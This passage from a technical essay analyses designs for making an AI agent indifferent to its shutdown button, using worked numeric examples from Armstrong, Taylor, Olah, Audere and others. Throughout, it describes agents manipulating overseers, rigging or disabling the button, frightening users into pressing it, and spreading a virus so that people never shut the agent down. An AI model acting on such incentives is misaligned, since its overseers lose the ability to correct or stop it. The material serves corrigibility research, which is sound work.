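The obvious repair changes only the bonus, to E[U_N | do(not Press); a_1]. The intervention cuts the arrow from the coin to the button, so the unpressed button no longer implies heads and the bonus falls to 5. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is still more than 5. The bonus now averages over heads and tails, but the agent collects it only after tails, when it would otherwise get 0. The same fault can also lower an arm's value. An arm that pressed the button on heads would be worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, so the agent would dismantle it.

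A second repair applies the intervention to the whole objective. Before any press, the agent ranks its actions by E[U_N | do(not Press); a_1], and after a press it maximises U_S. The coin is fair whether or not there is an arm, so building the arm and not building it are both worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, and if building the arm lowered U_N even slightly, it wouldn't build it. However, the agent plans with probabilities it doesn't believe, under which the button stays up even when the arm pushes it.

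The third repair keeps the agent's real probabilities and changes the bonus to what U_N would have been in the same case without the press. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the bonus is 0, because the coin would still have landed tails without the press. The arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

| Version | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original, conditioning on no press | 5 | 10 |
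| do(not Press) in the bonus only | 5 | 7.5 |
| do(not Press) in the whole objective | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus from the coin actually seen | 5 | 5 |

The third repair uses a counterfactual, and a bare intervention could not replace it. The counterfactual first conditions on what happened, including the coin landing tails, and only then removes the press. The first repair removes the press with the outcome of the toss still open.

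The formula can omit the coin as long as it keeps the evidence the press gives about it. Suppose the programmers again press the button one time in five, and the formula records only that somebody pressed it. With the arm in place, the probability of a press is 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from tails. Given a press, the expected U_N without the press is therefore 10 × 0.1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the arm is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1.67 = 5. The first repair leaves out this evidence and values the arm at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

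### Holding the press probability fixed

The second repair gives U_S no weight until somebody presses the button, so the agent has no reason to prepare for shutdown. Fixed weights such as 0.75 and 0.25 would give it one, but they may be far from the real chance of a press. Chris Olah proposed a way to use the real chance without giving the agent a motive to change it. Jessica Taylor formalised his proposal in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*.

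Under their rule, the agent looks for an action that is best when the press probability it produces is held fixed. In a simplified version that Arbital considers first, the agent scores each action a by

(1 − q) E[U_N | not Press; a] + q E[U_S | Press; a]

An action a* is stable if it has the highest score when q = P(Press; a*). The agent's choice affects q, but the agent holds q fixed when it compares a* with the alternatives.

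This version still conditions on the button, and it can fail to settle on an action. In Arbital's asteroid example, the asteroid will hit the Earth with probability 0.99. If the press probability is initially fixed at 0.1, the agent does best to commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, because a hit then belongs to the pressed case and gets a weight of only 0.1. But this commitment raises the real press probability to 0.99. With the press probability fixed at 0.99, committing to press if and only if the asteroid misses looks better, because a hit then belongs to the unpressed case and gets a weight of only 0.01. That commitment lowers the real press probability to 0.01, which makes the first commitment look better again.

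If the agent can choose at random between the two commitments, it can escape the cycle. Making each one half the time gives a press probability of 0.5, and at that probability the two look equally good. But the original fault remains, because the agent is then planning as if the asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting, when the real chance is still 99%.

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaces the conditions with interventions:

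(1 − q) E[U_N | do(not Press); a] + q E[U_S | do(Press); a], with q = P(Press; a*)

Setting the button by intervention makes its state independent of the asteroid. If both utility functions count a hit as −100 and a miss as 0, each term has an expectation of −99 under either commitment, so neither commitment is worth making. The agent also gains nothing from the arm in the coin example, because the arm doesn't change the coin's odds under do(not Press) or, presumably, the value of shutting down under do(Press).

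*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor and Olah, suggests a more direct method, which replaces the probability of a press given the action with a press probability that doesn't depend on the action. If presses do depend on the agent's actions, calculating this probability requires a distribution over those actions, which the designer has to specify. Taylor and Olah's rule uses the agent's own distribution, so the agent has to search for a stable point.

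### Four actions and a stable mixture

Taylor illustrates the rule with a small game. The agent can shut down at once, press its own button and then shut down, make ten paperclips, or destroy the button and make nine. Making ten paperclips causes the humans to press the button. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button first, and 0 for making paperclips.

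| Action | What happens to the button | Utility with the button held unpressed | Utility with the button held pressed | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down | Stays unpressed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Press, then shut down | Agent presses it | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3. Make ten paperclips | Humans press it | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Destroy it, make nine | Stays unpressed | 9 | 0 | 9 |

No single action is stable. Actions 1 and 4 leave the button unpressed, in which case the agent would rather have made ten paperclips. Actions 2 and 3 end with the button pressed, in which case it would rather have shut down at once.

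A random mixture can be stable. With q held fixed, the four actions score 10q, 5q, 10(1 − q) and 9(1 − q). At q = 0.5, the first and third both score 5, while the second scores 2.5 and the fourth 4.5. If the agent chooses between actions 1 and 3 with equal probability, the humans press the button half the time, so q is 0.5 and the agent is indifferent between the two actions.

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees equilibria in game theory, to prove that a stable mixture always exists. The problem is in effect a game between the agent and its own press probability, so a program that finds Nash equilibria could find such a mixture.

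Under the stable mixture, the agent neither presses nor destroys the button, as the rule intended, but its utility is always 0. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips, so its utility is 0. When it makes ten paperclips, the humans press the button and its utility is again 0. Destroying the button would have given it a utility of 9. The agent scores its plan at 5 because it treats the button as independent of its actions, but the humans press the button exactly when it has made paperclips.

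A comment on Taylor's post shows the same gap in a game against an opponent. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the opponent always matches it. A mismatch pays the agent 1, so it never earns anything. Under the rule, the agent flips a fair coin and treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own, so it values the flip at 0.5.

The gap can be smaller in longer games. In Taylor's ten-step version, the agent can make one paperclip per step, and the human presses the button after the eighth paperclip. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and otherwise the number of steps the agent spends shut down. One of her policies shuts down after seven paperclips half the time and after eight the other half. Treating the press as an independent coin flip gives this policy a score of 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5. Its real average is 4.5, because the human presses the button only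 in the runs with eight paperclips, so those runs score 2 and the runs with seven score 7.

Taylor calls that policy optimal, but this seems to hold only among policies that ignore the button. A policy that made eight paperclips, then stopped if it saw a press and otherwise continued to ten, would score 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 under the same pretence. But it would always cause the press, so it could not be stable by itself. Taylor also lists a policy that sometimes makes all ten paperclips and therefore keeps working after the press. She looked for another rule that would prevent this and found none that was reflectively stable, meaning that an agent following it would choose to keep it.

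### A rare event in place of the do-operator

A designer can get the effect of do() from ordinary conditional probabilities by adding a random device to the button. With a tiny probability ε, the device jams the button so that nobody can press it. With the same probability, it presses the button by itself. Otherwise it does nothing. The agent can see whether the button is down, but it can neither see nor influence the device. Its utility is

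(1 − q) U_N if the device jams the button

q U_S if the device presses the button

0 otherwise

where q is now a fixed weight. Nothing influences the device, so it works like the coin flip in a randomised experiment, and conditioning on what it did is the same as intervening. The agent's expected utility is therefore

ε × {(1 − q) E[U_N | do(not Press); a] + q E[U_S | do(Press); a]}

The factor ε doesn't change which action scores highest. Setting q to the press probability that the agent's own choice produces would recover Olah and Taylor's rule.

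The utility function has to refer to the device, not just the button. In the coin example with ε = 0.001 and no programmers, building the arm means that the button rarely stays unpressed unless the coin lands heads, so P(heads | not Press) = 0.4995/0.5 = 0.999. An agent that conditions on the button being unpressed would therefore still value the arm at 9.99. If it instead conditions on the device having jammed the button, the probability of heads is 0.5, and building the arm is worth no more than watching.

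This agent also switches goals at the right moment without any compensation term. If it sees that the button is down, it knows the device didn't jam it. Its utility can then be nonzero only if the device pressed the button, so it maximises U_S. If the button stays up, the same reasoning leads it to maximise U_N. Before it knows whether the button will go down, it has reason to gather resources and put off decisions that it would regret in one of the two cases. It has no reason to push the button or guard it, because doing so has no effect in the cases where its utility isn't zero.

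A positive q also helps with the subagent problem. In the heavy machinery example, an agent that leaves out the feature that makes the machinery obey the button gains 0.01 under U_N and loses 1,000 under U_S. The agent keeps the feature if 0.01(1 − q) is less than 1,000q, which is true when q is above about 1 in 100,000.

Armstrong's wire was an earlier use of the same idea, and it put all the weight on the rare case in which the signal fails. Armstrong notes that resetting the utilities in the opposite direction would make an agent act as if shutdown always worked. He adds that the designer could set the chance of failure to zero, but that this might interfere with the agent's calculation of counterfactuals. Probabilities conditional on failure would then be undefined, and the scheme relies on them. Agents with any of these designs choose actions by considering cases that almost never happen,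 which is also why they accept bad bets.

The rare event can be a person's intervention. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot working at the door of a concert. It can give an attendee a wristband marking them as old enough to drink, refuse one, or ask for identification. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward for serving people with wristbands, so it gives wristbands to everyone. A human checks 1% of the attendees at random and corrects any wrong wristbands.

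Armstrong and O'Rourke's repair bases the bar reward on two events the robot can't affect: that a human checked the attendee and found a valid ID, or that a human checked and found none. The robot keeps its separate reward for judging age correctly at the door. They prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. For the 1% of attendees who are checked, the human sets the wristband regardless of the robot's decision, so giving out wristbands too generously no longer leads to extra sales.

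They call this method a causal counterfactual and distinguish it from a policy counterfactual, in which the reward depends on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. For example, the robot's bar reward might depend on whether the attendee would have a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. To calculate this, the designer infers the starting conditions from what the robot did and saw, then replays events under the default policy. These are the usual steps of a counterfactual, except that the designer changes the robot's behaviour instead of the wristband. The robot can't influence the result, but people who want to direct the robot in the actual world can't influence it either. If such an agent had a shutdown button, it would respond to whether the button would have been pressed under the default policy, which might differ from what its operators actually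 did.

The paper also describes "effective disbelief", which resembles the second repair. If an agent's reward is the same constant whenever some event happens, the agent behaves as if the event were impossible. For instance, an agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds. The proof assumes that the agent cannot change the event's probability. The event can therefore be a failure in the wire that the agent cannot affect, but not the pressing of an ordinary shutdown button, since the agent could press or hide the button.

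### Compensation at the moment of the press

The third repair needs neither a rare event nor a special rule for choosing actions, only a more careful compensation term. Readers who commented on *Corrigibility* soon proposed one for its three-step model. Where the original f depended only on the first action, theirs also depends on the observation:

f(a_1, o) = max_b U_N(a_1, o, b) − max_b U_S(a_1, o, b)

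where b ranges over the possible second actions. After a press, the agent chooses a_2 to maximise U_S, the U_S terms cancel, and it is left with the most U_N it could have achieved from the same situation if it had carried on working. If nobody presses the button, it gets the most U_N it can achieve anyway. Its first action therefore maximises

E[U; a_1] = Σ_o P(o; a_1) max_b U_N(a_1, o, b)

The formula is the same whether or not the agent observes a press. Unlike the original agent, this one plans like a U_N maximiser that knows somebody may press the button but expects to carry on even if they do. After tails, it has lost its 10 whether or not the arm presses the button.

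The change is to the agent's response, and the button keeps its actual state. The formula compares shutting down after this press with continuing to work after it. This counterfactual differs slightly from one in which the button was not pressed, although the two give the same result in the coin example.

The discussion also produced a version that values both possible responses:

U = U_N(a_1, o, a_2) + max_b U_S(a_1, o, b) if o is not in Press

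U = U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + max_b U_N(a_1, o, b) if o is in Press

Whatever the agent observes, if it chooses the best a_2, its total is the highest available U_N plus the highest available U_S. Reclassifying an observation as a press or as no press doesn't change this sum, so the agent has no motive to influence the button. But it does care in advance about how well a shutdown would go. In the machinery example, obedient machinery is worth 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 and disobedient machinery is worth 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent spends the extra time.

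It would make the opposite choice if leaving out the feature gained more than 1,000 under U_N. This worried the commenters because the decisions where U_N is largest are also the most dangerous. An agent that thought it had to take over the world in order to save it might build an army of subagents and decide that making them obey the button wasn't worth the risk of failure. Increasing the weight on U_S everywhere would make the agent too cautious in small matters. One suggestion was to make U_S penalise large failures more heavily, but this gives the designer of U_S even more to get right.

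Over many steps, the agent can't set one compensation term in advance because its prospects keep changing. Armstrong's 2015 scheme therefore calculates the term when the change of goal happens, and carries over the constants from any earlier changes. An agent can go through a series of goals this way without any of the changes altering the total utility it expects. Armstrong proves that if the utilities the agent can produce are bounded, it acts as a pure U_N maximiser before the change and a pure U_S maximiser afterwards.

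His proof relies on three lemmas, two of which describe behaviour that a designer might not want. In one, the agent is indifferent to actions that affect only the utility function it is about to adopt, so it has no reason to give up even 0.01 of U_N to make the machinery obey the button. This counts against the claim by Soares and colleagues that Armstrong's version avoids the subagent problem.

Another lemma concerns timing. Suppose the agent can gain 3 units of U_N today or 4 tomorrow, and it knows that its goal will change tonight. It waits, because its compensation for the change will include the 4 units it would have gained. By tomorrow it will no longer want those units, so its makers get neither the 3 nor the 4. Armstrong points out that the agent will also sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain under its present goal. He thinks indifference requires this, but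 that it may still be undesirable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "seamless transition" and add the compensation as a one-off corrective reward at the time of the change. The corrective reward adds what the agent could still have expected under the old reward function and subtracts what it expects under the new one. If the concert robot's reward changes between the door and the bar, the subtraction cancels whatever the robot would gain from extra wristbands. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves whoever is wearing one. The arrangement isn't self-sustaining, because the agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a small extra reward might make it more stable.

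The idea came up again in 2025, in the comments on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*. The post reproduces material from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that material, a computer scientist keeps proposing ways to combine two utility functions. One proposal has the same fault as the original compensation term. It would lead the AI to frighten its user into pressing the button after every setback. A commenter replied with a scheme that he thought "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching between two goals without giving the AI a motive to control the button. He said it was very similar to Armstrong's indifference with a known correction for the problem of managing the news.

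In the commenter's illustration, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute he arrives before midnight. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When anyone presses it, a device compares his expected remaining journey times to the two places and adjusts his pay to keep the expected amount the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10. So Bob has no reason to press the button or to keep Alice away from it.

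Whether Bob can profit from managing the news depends on what the device takes into account. Suppose he has an hour left, and a road on his route is equally likely to be open or closed. The bridge is 20 minutes away if the road is open and 40 if it is closed, so he expects to earn £40 if it is open and £20 if it is closed, or £30 on average. He can arrange for Alice to hear about a closure immediately and press the button when she does.

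| The device compensates Bob for | Pay after a press | Average with the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| What he earns when nobody presses | £40 | £40 |
| What he expected just before the press | £30 | £35 |
| What he would expect knowing the road is closed | £20 | £30 |

These repeat the original formula, the first repair and the third repair. Calculating the compensation at the moment of the press is therefore not enough unless the calculation includes what the press reveals. The commenter's scheme meets this condition because the device uses traffic conditions at the time of the press. In an alternative version, an actuary calculates the compensation afterwards, knowing everything that happened.

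The objection about frightening the user doesn't apply to this scheme, because a setback lowers Bob's compensation by as much as it lowers his prospects. The commenter's claim holds for the narrow problem he describes, which covers the first three of the five requirements in *Corrigibility*, but not for the fourth. The commenter himself says Bob won't give up even a second to take a route that passes near both destinations, since the device will make up any loss if Alice presses the button.

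The scheme also depends on whose expectations set the compensation. Suppose Bob finds out that the road is closed, but the actuary never does. A press would then earn Bob £40 instead of £20, so he would want one. Armstrong and O'Rourke specify that the designer should use the agent's probabilities where they differ from the true ones. That removes the motive to exploit someone else's mistakes. But if the agent's own estimate determines its compensation, the agent can gain by tampering with the part of itself that makes the estimate.

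## What goes wrong when the button is treated as set from outside

An agent that plans under do(not Press) has no reason to build the arm, because the intervention cuts the arrow from the coin to the button. But it also cuts the arrow from the people who might press the button, so the agent plans for situations that hardly ever arise, such as people pushing the button while it stays up. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Jessica Taylor describes two results of this, bad bets and precautions against resistance. A comment on the rule she developed with Chris Olah adds a third, that the agent ignores signs that a press is coming.

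### Bad bets

Suppose people will try to press the button with probability 0.5, and the button always responds. Someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 10 if people try to press the button and it stays up. The ticket is worthless, because this never happens. Under do(not Press), however, the button stays up whatever people do, and its position is no evidence of whether they tried. The agent therefore values the ticket at

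P(Try | do(not Press)) × 10 = 0.5 × 10 = 5

and will pay any price below that. A seller with ordinary beliefs can take the agent's money without risk. An agent that conditions on the button staying up would refuse, since P(Try | not Press) = 0.

The rare-event version of the scheme has the same fault. If a hidden device jams the button one time in a thousand, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.005. The agent ignores the cases in which the device does nothing, so it still values the ticket at 5 when it considers U_N. Giving U_S some weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the weights are equal and both utility functions count money, the agent will pay up to 2.5.

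### Prevented resistance

People who push a shutdown button and see nothing happen will probably try something else. In Taylor's example, they use bombs. Suppose they always do this when the button fails, and that U_N is 10 if the agent works undisturbed and 0 if they bomb it. Under do(not Press), the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If manipulating people so that they would never use bombs lowers U_N by 1, the agent expects 9 from doing so, and therefore manipulates them.

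The agent is guarding against a very unlikely danger, because the real button works and nobody would need bombs. But the manipulation would still happen, and it would leave people without their fallback if the button ever failed for an ordinary reason, such as a broken wire.

Taylor credits Yudkowsky with noticing this problem. She considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but thinks this would be brittle and unrealistic.

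### Ignored warning signs

The comment on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes a game in which the agent can't affect the button. The agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses the button if the coin landed heads and leaves it alone if it landed tails. Suppose a paperclip is worth 6 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 4 if it isn't, and any other outcome is worth 0.

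The agent should obviously make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But the Olah and Taylor rule holds the press probability at 0.5 and treats the button as independent of the coin, so it scores a policy by

0.5 × 6 × P(paperclip) + 0.5 × 4 × P(staple)

| Policy | Score under the rule | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 2.5 | 5 |
| Always a paperclip | 3 | 3 |
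| Always a staple | 2 | 2 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 2.5 | 0 |

The agent always makes paperclips. The rule also gives the best and worst policies the same score, because they differ only in how they use the coin.

One reply defends this result on the grounds that the coin matters only through the button, and the rule was meant to make the agent ignore whatever works through the button. Another comment answers that the example shows the agent should also respond to events correlated with the button, without trying to influence it. For instance, if the agent saw people reaching for the button several steps before they pressed it, it would ideally conclude that its goal was wrong and begin a safe shutdown immediately. Under the rule, the agent would not treat the reaching as evidence that the button will be pressed.

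The agent could instead revise the press probability as evidence comes in. A comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a version that accounts for the agent's past actions but not the one it is considering. After doing something likely to provoke a press, the agent would start watching the button, although it might not have expected to.

In the coin game, the agent chooses correctly after the toss if it revises the press probability. Before the toss, however, the press probability is still 0.5 and the agent treats the button as independent of the coin, so it scores following the coin at 2.5 and always making paperclips at 3. If it can rewrite itself, it will commit to always making paperclips. The discussion raises the general form of this objection, which is that an agent that treats the button as independent of everything else may prefer to fix its current press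 probability permanently.

### What the intervention removes

In these examples, whether people try to press the button determines whether it goes down. Intervening on the button breaks this link, so that

P(Try | do(Press = x)) = P(Try)

for either position of the button. The agent misprices the ticket because it gives a positive probability to people trying and the button staying up. It prepares for bombs because people would use them in exactly that case. It ignores the coin because the coin predicts the button only through people's decision to press it.

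The designer wanted to remove only the agent's influence on the button, but the do-operator replaces the whole equation for Press, including the parts that describe other people. Taylor similarly traces both of the problems she identifies to the agent's strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. She thinks a solution without the causal counterfactual would be better, but is unsure whether one exists.

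Calculating compensation at the moment of the press, as in Bob's walk to Tower Bridge, does not change the equation for Press, so the agent knows that the ticket can never pay. But the agent may still want to disarm people, because its compensation depends on what it could have achieved by carrying on after the press, and people might well bomb a machine that carried on. The agent also ignores the coin in the staple game, since it plans only for U_N until somebody presses the button. If U_N rewards staples, it makes a staple every time.

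### Stratified indifference

Another approach changes the agent's action in the counterfactual instead of the button. Armstrong proposed this in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (2017), partly to avoid worlds in which people try to change the agent's goal and fail. He expected people in those worlds to try again, look for other ways to shut the agent down, or panic.

His *Simplified explanation of stratification* uses a sheet of paper on which people have written the agent's utility function. The agent will read the paper in an hour, but it can overwrite the paper first with a function that is easier to satisfy. A stratified agent maximises the function that *would* have been on the paper if it had done nothing. Overwriting the paper doesn't change which function that is, and may even do harm, because the agent's later self might follow the new text.

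For a shutdown button, let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent values an action a at

E_s(a) = P(not Press; ∅) E_N[U_N; a] + P(Press; ∅) E_S[U_S; a]

E_N is an average over the background conditions in which people would have left the button alone if the agent had done nothing, and E_S is an average over those in which they would have pressed it. The background is everything that is not an effect of the agent's action. To calculate either average, the agent supposes that it did nothing (∅), infers the background from what people would have chosen, then replaces ∅ with the action a and predicts the result. The policy counterfactual in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* follows the same pattern, with a default policy in place of ∅.

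Armstrong tests the formula on a lottery. In the report's notation, U_N starts at 0 and U_S at 0.5, and people are equally likely to press the button or not. The agent has a ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can raise whichever function it is then maximising to 1. The agent could also arrange for the button to stay up if and only if the ticket wins. Under the original compensation scheme, this trick is worth 1, because an unpressed button then implies a win.

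| | People would have left the button alone (value of U_N) | People would have pressed it (value of U_S) | Stratified value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Tie the button to the lottery | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The stratified agent loses 0.025 by tying the button to the lottery. If people would have pressed the button and the ticket wins, the trick makes the agent's later self spend the winnings on U_N instead of U_S. The lottery's odds stay at 10% because the agent never conditions on the button's actual position.

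This protection creates a serious problem for a shutdown button. In a comment, Taylor points out that people would have little reason to shut down an agent that did nothing, so P(Press; ∅) is close to zero and U_S gets almost no weight. She imagines that some people are "patient" and never shut down an idle machine, while others are "impatient" and do. The agent tries to find out which kind it is dealing with, and may ignore a real press unless the press helps it tell which. Armstrong agreed that this matched his proposal.

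Armstrong also acknowledges that the agent may disregard people who change their minds. The formula counts a change of mind that would have happened anyway, but leaves out one that happens because people saw the agent behave badly, since that change is an effect of the agent's action. This is unfortunate, because bad behaviour is the main reason to have a shutdown button. Armstrong suspects that the difficulty is fundamental, because a causal diagram may not show whether an agent is informing people or manipulating them.

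*Stratified learning and action* suggests that the default policy could be to study human values obsessively rather than to do nothing. The agent would maximise the values that such a study would have revealed, without having to carry it out. This matters when the study would be harmful, for example if it involved taking people apart to find out what they want. But the agent must predict the results of a study it never carries out, and an actual press of the button still counts only as evidence.

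Armstrong later found, in *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, that the stratified agent is not always indifferent. In his example, two events each have probability 0.5. One determines whether people choose U_N or U_S, and the other determines which of the two functions equals 1 and which equals 0. If the agent does nothing, people always choose the function that equals 0. The agent can reverse the correlation so that they always choose the one that equals 1.

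Suppose people's choice comes first and the agent changes the other event. The value of each function that people would have chosen rises from 0 to 1, so the stratified value does too. If the agent leaves the values alone and changes people's choice, the functions they would originally have chosen stay at 0 and the agent gains nothing, although the final joint distribution is the same as in the first case. Armstrong considers the first behaviour sensible because it resembles waiting to learn what people want and then providing it, but this behaviour does not fit his definition of indifference.

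The agent is also not reflectively stable. It has an incentive to learn what people would have chosen, but no particular reason to preserve the button they use to choose. Armstrong suggests that compensation payments could correct this.

### Bias and influence

Armstrong uses two criteria to judge whether an agent can manipulate the process that sets its goal. He first called them freedom from bias and freedom from influence. The published versions appear in a paper on agents that learn their reward function while also trying to maximise it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with, on average. They call it "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but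 not alter. In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is the reward function, h is the complete history of actions and observations, and μ is the environment. The history affects the probability of R only through what it reveals about μ.

The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer settles the matter. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1, so the child would gain by steering the answer towards banking.

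| What the parents would answer | Does the choice of parent change the odds of "banker"? | Can it change the answer in a given case? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with either answer equally likely | No | No |
| Each answer is an independent fair coin flip | No | Yes |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

The process is uninfluenceable if the parents agree. If their answers are independent, it is unriggable, but the child can still influence it. If the parents disagree and the child knows what each will say, the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

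Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward without changing which side it will play. Whether or not it does, there is a 0.5 chance that a white victory will be the rewarded outcome, so the process is unriggable. But after the reversal, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

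An agent can rig an ordinary shutdown button by pressing it. It could also influence the button without biasing it. For example, if people would press the button half the time, the agent could build a robot that flips a coin and presses it on heads. A commenter used this example to question how Armstrong had classified the earlier schemes, and Armstrong accepted the correction. The causal version, which relies on a random device, is unbiased and uninfluenceable, while the evidential version, which conditions on the button itself, is biased and open to influence.

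The causal version therefore passes both tests, yet it makes bad bets and prepares for bombs. The tests cover only how the agent's actions affect its goal, not whether the cases that determine the goal resemble the world in which the agent acts.

Armstrong also proposed a method that corrects for bias without changing the agent's predictions. At the time, he thought it was the best form of indifference he had found. The agent keeps its ordinary prediction of the probability that people will choose U_N, along with a second estimate that excludes the average change its own actions cause. It uses the second estimate to determine how much weight to give U_N.

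For example, suppose both estimates start at 0.5 and the agent flatters its programmers. Its prediction rises to 0.8 or 0.6 with equal probability, depending on how they react. The average rise is 0.2, so the agent subtracts 0.2 and gives U_N a weight of 0.6 or 0.4. It still learns from the programmers' reaction, but the flattery doesn't raise the average weight. Nothing distorts the agent's beliefs about the button, so it has no reason to buy the worthless ticket.

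The correction is harder to apply when the bias is large. Suppose the agent arranges for people to leave the button alone only if it wins a lottery with a 10% chance. Its average prediction for U_N falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Adding back 0.4 would give U_N a weight of 1.4 after a win, so Armstrong's method limits that weight to 1 and sets the weight after a loss to about 0.44, which returns the average to 0.5 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.44). After a loss, people press the button, but the agent still gives U_N about 44% of the weight instead of simply shutting down. Armstrong acknowledges that accumulated corrections can leave the agent with a different goal from the one people chose.

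He says that this method avoids the lottery problem. It greatly reduces the reward for tying the button to the lottery, but some remains if a win is worth more under U_N than under U_S. Suppose a win is worth 10 under U_N and every other outcome is worth 0. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. Tying the button to the lottery gives U_N its full weight exactly when the ticket wins, which raises the expected value to 0.1 × 10 = 1. The average weight hasn't changed, so this is influence without bias, as in the chess example. Armstrong notes that extending the correction to cover influence leads back to stratification.

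### Indifference and sane bets

Some bad bets may be unavoidable for an indifferent agent. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, LessWrong, 2023) shows that two attractive conditions conflict. Under the weak indifference condition discussed earlier, the agent should prefer an action that is better both given a press and given no press. Under the "sane pure bets" condition, if two actions lead to the same probability of a press, the agent should prefer the one with higher expected utility overall.

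The proof replaces the button with a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one side will win. The agent should be indifferent to who wins but can profit by betting on the result. It sends a courier with a bet to one of the countries. The courier is a persuasive advocate of peace, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

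| Destination and bet | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | P(Northland wins) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Northland, on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| To Northland, on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| To Southland, on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| To Southland, on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane bets requires the agent to bet on Southland rather than Northland, since 0.8 is more than 0.1. But weak indifference favours sending him to Southland with the same bet, which saves the fee and pays 0.1 more whoever wins. If he goes to Southland, sane bets requires a bet on Northland. Weak indifference then favours sending him to Northland with that bet, which again saves the fee. But when he goes to Northland, the agent prefers to bet on Southland, so its preferences run in a circle.

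Audere shows how to construct a decision with a similar conflict for any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally. A commenter translates the war story into a shutdown problem. Visiting Northland corresponds to acting in a way that looks dangerous, so that people probably press the button, and visiting Southland corresponds to looking safe. Betting on Northland corresponds to starting long projects that would lose much of their value if interrupted, and betting on Southland corresponds to doing work that can stop at any moment.

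The original scheme in *Corrigibility* makes the agent's expected utility the same given a press and given no press. Audere shows that such an agent must break the sane bets condition. For example, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, no matter how likely a press is. Conditioning on the button avoids the worthless ticket but leads the agent to accept other bad bets.

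In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three further theorems. They show that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thornley and Audere both use such results to guide design, since the results identify conditions that a successful agent must break. Audere recommends looking for agents that break one of the two conditions in clear and limited ways, so that the resulting mistakes are safe or small.

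A designer might end up with an agent that makes unreasonable bets. One commenter proposed an agent that cares only about what happens while its "on switch" is on, because he didn't want it to plan for good outcomes for itself after a press. Audere replied that this agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press the button.

Another commenter argues that the sane bets condition can be dangerous. An agent that wants to raise human intelligence could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes people love the agent and never want to shut it down. If the probability of a button press is close to zero either way and the virus works sooner, sane bets requires the agent to release the virus.

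The commenter suggests using fixed weights and replacing conditions with interventions, which is essentially the formula that Taylor criticised. This avoids the asteroid problem, but it doesn't obviously stop the virus. With the button held in the up position, the virus still raises intelligence sooner, with the added advantage that nobody will turn to bombs.

Giving up weak indifference seems less serious. In the earlier example with outcomes of 0, 5 and 10, the condition requires an agent to pay for an extra press that improves nothing. An agent that plans under do(not Press) would refuse to pay, so it violates weak indifference for a good reason. But it also violates sane bets when it buys the worthless ticket.

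Compensating the agent at the moment of the press also gives up weak indifference, and the agent then gets the odds of the ticket right. It still makes some bad bets. For example, Armstrong's agent passes up a gain today for a slightly larger one tomorrow, even though its goal will change tonight.

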